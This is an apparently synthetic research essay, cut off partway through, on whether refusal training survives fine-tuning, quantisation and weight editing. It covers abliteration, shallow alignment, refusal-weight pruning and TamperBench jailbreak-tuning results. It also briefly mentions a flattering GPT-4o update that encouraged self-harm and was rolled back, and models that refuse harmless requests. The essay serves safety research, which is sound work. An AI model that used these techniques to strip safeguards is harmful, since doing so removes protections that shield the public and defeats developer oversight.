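# Leaky Abstractions and Deployed AI: Does Safety Set at the API Survive Access to Weights, Fine-Tuning and Quantisation?

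## Abstraction in software and the layers of a deployed AI model

In software, an abstraction is a simplified way of using something complicated. Someone who opens a document on a laptop sees a named file in a folder, while the operating system manages where its bits are stored on the disk. Most people use AI models in a similar way. A large language model, a program that answers text with text, usually runs on its developer's servers, and customers query it through an API, an interface that returns the model's replies and hides everything else. To those customers, the model looks like a single object with consistent behaviour, which includes declining dangerous requests. Behind the interface are several layers of software and a very large file of numbers, and many people can now get access to them. Some companies retrain their models on a customer's data, and others publish the whole file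 for anyone to download. A safety test run through the API measures what all the layers do together, so it is unclear how much of the result holds after one of them is changed.

### What an abstraction promises, and how it leaks

Software engineers have met a version of this problem before, and the standard example comes from the internet. Data crosses the network in small packets carried by a protocol called IP, which does not guarantee that they will arrive, or that they will arrive undamaged and in order. Most programs never have to deal with this because they use a second protocol, TCP, which runs on top of IP and is designed to deliver data complete and in order. The sending machine numbers the data, waits for confirmations and resends whatever is not confirmed, and the receiving machine sorts the pieces before passing them on. A programmer writing an email client can therefore treat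 the connection as a reliable stream of data.

The programmer Joel Spolsky used this arrangement to make a general point in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, a 2002 essay on his website Joel on Software. In his example, if a pet snake chews through the network cable, nothing arrives however often TCP resends the data. If the computer shares an overloaded hub, only some packets get through, so TCP still delivers the data, but slowly. In both cases, a problem in the lower layer affects someone who should have been able to ignore that layer. Spolsky called this a leak, and his law reads: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

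Spolsky's example of remote files is closer to what might go wrong with an AI model. Unix systems can use NFS, which lets programs treat a file on another machine as if it were on their own. If users' home directories are on a remote disk, the files that say where to forward their mail are there too. When the file server goes down, the mail software can't find a user's forwarding file and handles incoming mail as though the user had never asked for forwarding. Spolsky says a few messages were lost this way. The overloaded hub only delayed its user, but this failure made the software do the wrong thing, even though the mail program itself had no fault.

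Spolsky supported his law of leaky abstractions with examples, not a proof, but his notion of a leak does not depend on the law. A leak occurs when a detail of a lower layer affects someone using a higher one.

### Down through the layers

The lowest layer of a deployed language model is its weights, the numbers that are learned in training and determine how the model responds. A large model has billions of them. The next layer is the inference stack, which is everything that uses the weights to produce replies. The provider's filters and account rules sit above that.

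The kind of access a person has determines which layers of a deployed model they can reach. An ordinary API takes text and returns text. A fine-tuning API also takes new data, which the provider uses for fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and change them. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) contrasts open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi with models such as Claude and GPT, which customers can reach only through an API. People who don't want to run an open-weight model themselves can rent access from a third-party host, a company that serves other developers' models. Developers may also change the kind of access they offer to a model. Thinking Machines Lab, which has published two open-weight models, proposed in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) to release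 models in stages, which could include monitored API access and hosted fine-tuning before the weights are released.

The top layer is the rules of the account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) commit the company to monitoring and enforcement, and warn customers that they may lose access if they break the rules or get around its safeguards. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed twenty ways of controlling a model while it runs, using evidence from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that all four companies restrict who may use a model and how much. Anthropic's published limits run from 50 requests a minute on the lowest tier to 4,000 on Tier 4. Controls at this layer don't depend on which model is running. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) points out that a rate limit works the same way whether the model behind it is GPT-5.5 or a fine-tuned Qwen. The limit still holds if somebody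 swaps the weights, as long as the traffic passes through the provider.

The next layer consists of filters, which are separate programs that check the request before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user, and block what breaks the rules. The companies in Ansari's survey have built them differently. Amazon sells a configurable filter as a paid extra. Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free classifier that customers can call before or after the model. Google lets customers set the blocking threshold for four categories of harm, but gives them no control over its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data. Google also runs its own check for suspected abuse material on images that its cloud customers send to Anthropic's models, independently of Anthropic. So even under plain API access, the developer, the cloud platform or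 the customer may control a filter.

Below the filters, the software puts the request into its final form by adding a system prompt and applying a chat template. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message, and the chat template is the fixed format that marks where the instructions end and the user's turn begins. Both can make a large difference to the model's output. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public French government site where people compare models. The site at first served open-weight models with no system prompt, while proprietary models typically came with default instructions from their makers. One of the open models needed a system prompt before it performed comparably.

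Sampling is the layer that selects the words of a reply. At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the serving software picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. The pick depends on settings such as temperature. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it takes less probable ones more often, so a model could refuse a request nine times and answer it on the tenth. The serving software can also affect behaviour. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) reports that, in tests of small models on five serving programs with four sets of generation settings, the measured behaviour varied with the software as well as with the model.

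The number format of the weights can also change. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation stores them in fewer bits by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. A four-bit format allows sixteen. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. The model then takes up less memory and costs less to run, but nearly every weight differs slightly from its original value.

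Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to do this that takes relatively little computing power, because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might train a matrix B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and a matrix A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. Together, A and B contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

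The table shows who controls each layer under the four kinds of access. Its column for third-party hosts is about open-weight models.

| Layer | API access | Fine-tuning API | Third-party host | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account rules and monitoring | Developer or cloud platform | Developer or cloud platform | Host | Nobody outside; the licence is the only rule |
| Input and output filters | Developer or cloud platform; customer sets some | Same as API access | Host, if it runs any | Whoever runs the copy |
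| System prompt and chat template | Developer sets the template and any default instructions; customer adds more | Same as API access | Host sets the template; customer usually writes the prompt | Whoever runs the copy |
| Sampling | Customer, within the developer's limits | Same as API access | Customer, within the host's limits | Whoever runs the copy |
| Number format | Developer | Developer | Host | Whoever runs the copy |
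| Weights | Developer | Developer makes the change; customer chooses the data | Host; customer too, if the host sells retraining | Whoever runs the copy |

Fine-tuning APIs are unusual because they let customers change the bottom layer, the weights, without direct access to it. In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads at least ten example conversations, OpenAI updates the weights, and the customer queries the new model through the usual API. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, warned that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. These services were common by then, and customers could fine-tune all four models compared in *Beyond Release* (2025): Llama 3.1, DeepSeek v3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only Llama and DeepSeek had public weights. OpenAI is now winding down its service. According to its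 *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers can start no new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Other companies still sell fine-tuning, such as Together AI, whose *Together Post-Training* service covers Qwen, GLM and Kimi models.

Customers of third-party hosts may not know what is running. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 29 hosts in a sample from late 2025, of which 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. It notes that hosts of the same model can differ in their safety wrappers, quantisation and context length, and it treats the provider's endpoint at a given time, not the model name, as the thing to measure. *compar:IA* warns that some hosts may serve versions at 8 bits or lower without disclosing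 it. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy and found that the match varied substantially from host to host. Heavy quantisation could explain a poor match, but so could an innocent difference in chat template.

Downloading a model gives the user every layer at once. A developer who hosts a model can monitor and limit its use, update the safeguards, cut off an abuser or withdraw the model, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer loses all these controls over downloaded copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not have done the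 same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. A downloaded model still has a licence, but the licence is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

### Three kinds of safeguard

Developers rarely rely on one protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a defence-in-depth approach that combines model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Someone who has only the weights does not have all of these protections. Layering them is sensible engineering, but it makes results from the API hard to interpret. A refusal of a dangerous request may come from the weights, a system prompt or a filter that stopped the request before the model processed it, and the caller generally cannot tell which. *compar:IA*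 raises the same difficulty about proprietary models in general, noting that nobody outside can verify whether a reply comes from the language model alone.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop the most capable models. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) sorts the protections in use by what they act on. These categories reduce to three kinds of safeguard when the question is which protections survive a change to the lower layers.

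An external safeguard is any protection outside the weights, such as account checks, monitoring, filters or a cautious system prompt. These safeguards are in the upper layers of the table and work on traffic that passes through them. Ansari expects that such controls can persist when a customer fine-tunes a model on a provider's platform. But they are, as Casper and colleagues put it, trivial to disable for somebody with a downloaded copy, who can run the weights without the filter.

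Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers train it on examples of refusals or reward it for refusing, and the resulting behaviour is stored in the weights. (Interpretability researchers have found a direction in models' internal activations, called the refusal direction, that correlates with refusing.) Anyone who downloads the weights therefore gets both the refusal behaviour and the dangerous knowledge, because refusal training changes how the model responds to requests but leaves most of what it has learned in place.

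Knowledge limitation means that the model never learned the dangerous material or has lost it. Developers can filter the material out of the training data or try to remove it after training, which researchers call unlearning. This safeguard is also in the weights. If the model lacks dangerous knowledge, a user gains little by talking it out of refusing. The Frontier Model Forum lists some weaknesses of this approach. Someone can restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning or paste it into the prompt. Modest retraining on a small dataset may reverse unlearning. Much of the relevant science also makes a model useful to doctors and biologists, so a developer cannot filter all of it out without damaging the product.

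### What it means for a safeguard to survive

A safeguard survives a change if, when measured again afterwards, it stays within a stated tolerance. Researchers usually measure refusals by the attack success rate, which is the share of a set of harmful requests that the model fulfils. A judge, often another language model, decides which requests count as fulfilled. A lower rate is safer. The rate depends on both the requests and the judge, so comparing rates before and after a change is valid only if both stay the same.

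Suppose a model fulfils 2 of 100 harmful requests, and the tolerance is five percentage points. If the quantised version fulfils 4 and a fine-tuned version fulfils 30, the refusals have survived quantisation but not fine-tuning. With a tolerance of one point, they would have survived neither, so the claim that "the safeguards still work" means little unless it states the tolerance. A tolerance can also be too tight for the test, since with only 100 requests a rise from 2 to 4 could easily be chance.

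OpenAI applies a rule of roughly this kind to its customers' models. After each fine-tuning job, it tests the new model in 13 categories of harm, including self-harm instructions, threats and advice on illicit acts. OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category in advance and blocks deployment if too many examples in any category fail. The thresholds apply only to the new model's results, so a model could get noticeably worse than the original and still pass. That may well be the right test for a company deciding what to deploy, but comparing results from before and after fine-tuning is more informative about what fine-tuning does to a safeguard.

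The reason for a change also matters. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters, or a student who quantises one to fit on a laptop, is not trying to remove the safeguards. For changes made in good faith, a decent sample of ordinary changes can show what typically happens. Most of Spolsky's leaks are similarly unintentional, such as a file server going down. The overloaded hub is an exception, because in his telling annoyed system administrators plugged the user into it as a punishment. Someone who wants to remove a safeguard will try one change after another and keep whichever works, so the worst result matters more than the typical one.

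Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which both benign and adversarial fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as released. They also argue that people who set out to remove any model's safeguards can do so with enough fine-tuning on enough data. If that is right, no safeguard in downloadable weights survives every attack, and what remains to be measured is tamper resistance, the effort needed to remove the safeguard. Several groups have proposed safeguards meant to increase that effort, even for people who can retrain the weights directly. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* examines some of these through case studies and cautions against relying on them too heavily in their current state.

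## Interpretability experiments: how refusal is stored in the weights

How hard it is to remove refusal training depends partly on how the training changed the weights. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model while it produces a reply, have found that refusal can be separated from ability fairly easily in the open-weight models they have examined. If a model instead used the same weights to decline a request for a nerve agent and to understand chemistry, nobody could remove one without damaging the other.

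### Removing a direction

A language model processes text in a few dozen stages, also called layers. These all lie within the weights, unlike the layers of a deployed system described above. At each layer the model has a list of numbers, its activations, for every token. In Qwen 2.5 14B the list has 5,120 numbers. Each layer adds something to the list, and the model uses the final version to compute the probability of each possible next token. The list can be treated as a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. The further the point lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present.

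A two-dimensional example shows how an edit could remove refusal and leave the rest. Suppose the first number measures how much a request has to do with chemistry, and the second measures how inclined the model is to refuse. A dangerous chemistry question puts the model at (3, 4), and the refusal direction is r = (0, 1). The point lies 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4 units along r. Subtracting 4 times r gives (3, 0), which removes the inclination to refuse without changing the chemistry value. For any point x and any direction r of length 1, the rule is x′ = x − (x · r)r.

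In the toy case, the edit removes one feature without changing the other because the two are at right angles. If some ability used the direction (0.6, 0.8), the edit would damage it by reducing the point's component along that direction from 5 to 1.8. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether refusal is separable in a real model.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in the activations that controls refusal. They tested 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This gave a candidate direction for every layer and several token positions, and they kept the one that performed best on separate prompts. The unmodified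 models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers suppressed the direction at every layer, refusals fell sharply and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

These interventions are better evidence of what causes refusal than the averages are, because harmful and harmless prompts differ in many ways, and a difference in activations might merely accompany refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that in Llama 3.2 3B, layer 7 separated harmful from harmless prompts most clearly, but interventions there did not control refusal in both directions, while interventions at layer 10 did.

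Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent by editing the weights so that they never write to the refusal direction, a technique now known as abliteration. The edit barely changed Llama 3 70B's scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (79.9 to 79.8), or on a test of school mathematics (91.2 to 90.8). The exception was TruthfulQA, where scores fell consistently across models, from 61.8 to 59.5 in this one. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models learn to refuse. Part of the loss may come from an imprecise direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found directions by optimisation instead of averaging, which reduced the TruthfulQA loss by 40% on average.

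So in these 13 models the direction is a cause of refusal, and suppressing it reduces their abilities only slightly. It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could represent "harm" or "danger", and they describe their work as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how best to extract the direction.

### The first few tokens and a small share of the weights

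Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, though it could in principle make every part of a harmful reply less likely. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so lowering the first is enough to make the whole reply rare. If the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.001 and every later token has a probability of 1, the model will produce that answer about once in a thousand tries. But if something else supplies the first token, the model will complete the answer every time.

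Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions, which had not gone through safety training. They measured how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed at each position in a set of harmful answers. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

They then showed that a refusal opening alone can make a base model look safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of their 330 test requests, and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When they started each reply with an apology and the words "but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0% without any training. Other refusal openings left higher rates, up to 16.4%. Text that begins with a refusal usually goes on refusing, and the base models had learned this from ordinary writing. Safety training can therefore make a model pass a safety test just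 by making such an opening likely.

The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't begin with a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. When a developer instead trains the model by scoring its own replies, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

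Shallow training would also help explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The first few tokens of the model's responses changed most. To test the explanation, they repeated this kind of fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and constrained later tokens only weakly. The attack success rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it, which is good evidence that most of the protection was in the first few tokens. Only a company that controls the fine-tuning could impose such a penalty.

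Safety training doesn't have to be this shallow. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which extended the effect of safety training to later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of training. Across three models, this suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as standard training did, and the gain persisted between tokens 20 and 100.

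In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models by how much each mattered to refusing harmful requests and how much it mattered to following ordinary instructions. Removing the weights that mattered most to refusing ended refusals in the 7B model, but also cut its average accuracy on six general tests from 0.58 to about 0.35, roughly what guessing would score. They then removed only those refusal weights that mattered little to ordinary instructions. Removing these weights, under 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90% and kept accuracy above 0.5.

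A fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.5 would still be a real loss. Three of the six tests offer two answers and three offer four, so guessing scores about 0.375, and the fall would remove more than a third of the model's lead over guessing. Their other method did less damage. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces like those that LoRA adds, and removes the pieces that matter only to refusal. One such edit changed at most 2.5% of the pieces and left accuracy at 0.58, but the model stopped refusing 71% of the harmful requests. The scoring favoured the edits, because any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, even a useless one.

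Freezing the few weights that refusal depends on may not protect it during fine-tuning. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on 50 harmless examples, the attack success rate was 0.91 whether they froze nothing or nearly half the weights. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. A few weights can thus be necessary for refusal in the released model, even though changes to other weights can also defeat it.

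### More than one direction

Later work also found that removing a direction can suppress refusal, but it found more than one such direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A refusal cone is the set of all directions made by mixing a few basic directions in non-negative amounts, where every mixture controls refusal. If the toy model had a third number, for instance, (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and their mixture (0, 0.6, 0.8) might all control refusal. Directions became less reliable as the cones gained dimensions, and larger Qwen models seemed to support more dimensions.

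Several directions could still reflect one mechanism. Even two directions at right angles can interact, because removing one in an early layer alters what later layers compute. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions where removing one leaves the other's presence unchanged at every layer. They found several, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together suppressed refusal better than removing the direction found by averaging. However, they had optimised all of them towards the same target answers and could not rule out mechanisms that their search had missed.

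In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extended the question to 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to incomplete requests and to tasks beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions for these kinds by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 66 to 53 degrees). But adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect, which was to make the model refuse more of everything. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the same model's refusal direction into parts that match categories of request, and it also links those parts to the vocabulary of refusing.

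Removing directions was more selective. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals broadly. A single direction is therefore too simple a description of refusal, but the extra structure may not make refusal much harder to edit out.

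### Recognising harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can represent a request as harmful in its activations and still answer it. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template, requests clustered by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

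They also checked that the two directions have different effects. They gave models a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, and asked whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the refusal direction carried the judgement of harm, adding it should have changed the answer too.

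Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on this internal judgement. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' earlier finding that over half of the attention heads in Llama 2 7B (small components that move information between tokens) distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with more than 95% accuracy. But removing the most accurate heads was a poor way to stop refusals. Information about harm seems to be spread widely through these models, and the step from that information to a refusal seems easier to break. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that models refuse far less when the template tokens after the instruction are missing, so even an unedited model's refusals depend partly on the software around it.

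The information also persists into the reply, which qualifies the idea that safety is only a few tokens deep. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful replies became easier to detect from a model's activations as they grew longer. The signal was clear mainly when researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and was much weaker at the reply's own tokens.

Studies disagree about how well the harmfulness signal survives jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. *HARC* (2026) also finds two separable directions but reports that jailbreaks suppress both. Zhao and colleagues built a filter that reads the harmfulness signal, and it performed about as well as a dedicated safety classifier. Because the filter is an external safeguard,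 it would be useful mainly to a provider.

### Looking for refusal in particular layers

Each layer of a model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which transforms each token's activations separately. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training and counted how many requests the modified models refused. Their largest test used 100 harmful requests that a safety-trained 7B model refused and its counterpart fulfilled. Copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8. The MLP weights also transferred excessive caution, as the model that received them refused 33 of 100 harmless requests.

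Zong and colleagues then added the MLP weights four layers at a time, always choosing the block that helped most. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of requests. But on the 100 harmful requests, that block alone produced 13 refusals. Six of the seven blocks produced 64, and adding the last one lowered the count to 61. Some layers contributed more to refusal than others, but no single block accounted for it, and the blocks' effects were not additive.

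*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found refusal less concentrated in a Llama model. The experiment replaced the output of a single attention head with its output on a prompt the model had answered. This reversed 3 of 49 mistaken refusals of harmless requests and none of 10 refusals of harmful ones. The result fits the small role of attention in the transplants, but the few reversals came from late layers rather than layers 8 to 11. In 40 pairs of prompts, *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that the layers able to trigger refusal lie deeper at later tokens.

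Some of this disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored layers with pruning methods like those of Wei and colleagues, and also by how much safety fell when they added noise to a layer or rounded its weights. The two approaches identified different layers. Removing a layer may greatly reduce safety even if small errors in that layer do not, so the effects of deleting weights are a poor predictor of the effects of quantisation.

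### Refusal before safety training

Some base models refuse many harmful requests without safety training, although the findings above could suggest that safety training adds a thin layer of refusal to a model that would otherwise answer anything. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful requests and found that they refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't just failing to answer.

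In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal direction from the chat model also controlled refusal in the base model. Suppressing it removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. In these two models, safety training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. Abliteration can therefore remove even the refusals that the model would have made before safety training.

ChatGPT refusals in the web data may explain some of the base models' refusals, but not all of them. LLaMA 1 7B's web data predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half the requests. However, its refusals were short and blunt, or claimed not to understand, and suppressing the direction didn't stop them. Pythia 12B, whose data is also older and better documented, refused 13% in a check posted under the article. Commenters noted that developers of newer base models filter their training data and sometimes add synthetic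 text or instruction examples, so a "base" model may already have had something like safety training. Some refusal evidently comes from ordinary text, but how much is unclear. The exact rates also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

### Newer and larger models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and many of the models date from 2023 or 2024. Arditi and colleagues warned that their finding might not extend to larger models or to proprietary ones, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) concludes from later studies that refusal in newer models is not a single direction. Russinovich nevertheless removed refusal from eight models in five families, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5 122B, and the capability behind it remained. The later evidence therefore supports the separation between refusal and ability better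 than it supports the original claim that refusal is a single direction. However, the open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than twenty times as many as the largest of those eight models.

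## Controlled experiments on open weights: retraining and editing refusal away

If a model's refusals are separable from its ability, anyone who holds the weights should be able to remove the refusals and keep most of the ability. Researchers have tested this on open-weight models by retraining them on new data or editing their weights directly, then comparing each model's refusals and test scores before and after.

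### Why a little training is enough

Retraining takes few resources partly because few numbers have to change. The rank-8 LoRA in the earlier example trains only about 0.4% as many numbers as full fine-tuning of the same weight matrix. This saves a lot of memory, because a computer has to store several extra values for every number it trains.

The rank also limits what the training can do. At rank 8, the change to the matrix's output is a mixture of the same eight directions for every input. That would seriously restrict teaching a model a new subject, but it hardly matters for removing refusals. Abliteration subtracts a single direction from each matrix it edits, a rank-1 change, and this was enough to suppress most refusals in the models Arditi and colleagues tested.

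In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with LoRA and reported that this efficiently undid its safety training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) cites their work to support the claim that hostile fine-tuning often removes refusal without adding new harmful abilities.

### TamperBench

Early results were hard to compare because each group chose its own attacks, data and measures. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The set included base models, chat models and five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences.

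They tampered with each model in nine ways. Two methods fine-tuned it on harmless passages from books, with and without LoRA. Two more used harmful requests paired with compliant answers, with and without LoRA, and another used the same material in French. Three were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds framing like that in jailbreak prompts to the harmful training examples. The ninth left the weights unchanged and altered the model's internal representation of the prompt as the model ran.

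Fine-tuning results depend on settings such as the size of each training step, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a model is resistant. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran an automated search of 40 attempts for each combination of model and fine-tuning method. They scored the results with StrongREJECT, which rates replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they are.

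They then discarded any attempt that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question, by more than 10% of its original value. Qwen3 8B originally scored 59%, so a tampered version had to score at least 53%. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B found using full fine-tuning scored 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

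A model in that condition might agree to help with a weapon and then get the chemistry wrong. StrongREJECT could still rate its answers highly, because an answer can be specific and convincing without being correct. The capability limit removes many such cases but is imperfect. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding usually fell by that much too, but MMLU-Pro was uncorrelated with LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biology research. Staying within the limit is therefore better evidence that a tampered model can still write code than that it could help in a laboratory.

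Even with the limit, tampering raised the worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74 for all 21 models. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Their averages across all the malicious methods were nearly as high, at 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker wouldn't need to find one particular method. One form of jailbreak-tuning produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. Ordinary LoRA on harmful data averaged 0.81, compared with 0.82 for full fine-tuning, even though LoRA trains far fewer weights.

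In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, increasing the harmful training data nearly fiftyfold raised the best scores only from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

These scores after tampering don't all represent the same loss of safety. Mistral 7B Instruct, for example, already scored 0.64 before tampering. A model can also score lower because it is less capable. After malicious tampering, the Qwen3 0.6B base model averaged 0.76 and the 8B version 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were less specific and convincing. Scores also vary with the evaluator. A second StrongREJECT evaluator gave Llama 3 8B Instruct an average of 0.76 after malicious tampering, instead of 0.85. The reported scores are the highest from many attempts, so they are probably somewhat higher than the same tampered models would get on new requests.

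#### Harmless training data

Fine-tuning on passages from books also raised scores, with little loss of ability. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious kinds. The harmless data contained nothing that would teach a model to comply with dangerous requests, so refusal can weaken as a side effect of learning something else.

However, Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful result here too. Someone fine-tuning in good faith wouldn't run 40 versions and keep the least safe one, so the 0.35 is better read as a bad case than a typical result.

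#### Larger and defended models

In preliminary checks, larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. After LoRA on harmful data, Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8B version. Under jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3 32B reached 0.88 and the 8B version 0.89. Two large models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect refusal to become harder to remove as models grow.

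The five defended models did little better than the undefended original. A defence called CRL lowered the average after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference to the average after malicious tampering. TAR, which simulates tampering during training, lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also badly damaged the model, which scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the original. This was partly because the TAR model often gave answers in the wrong format, but a grader that accepted those answers raised its score only to 0.24. The 10% limit doesn't count this loss, because it compares each tampered model with the same model before tampering.

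Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three 8B models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. In a weaker attack, where training was short and nearly all the data was harmless, a tuned version of the Booster defence reduced Qwen3 8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength LoRA, the score was still at least 0.82 with every version of the two defences they tuned. Such a defence might help against a careless customer or a half-hearted attack, but it would not stop a persistent attacker.

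### The capability behind the refusals

StrongREJECT scores don't show how much dangerous knowledge a model can provide once it stops refusing. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated this for Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion weights.

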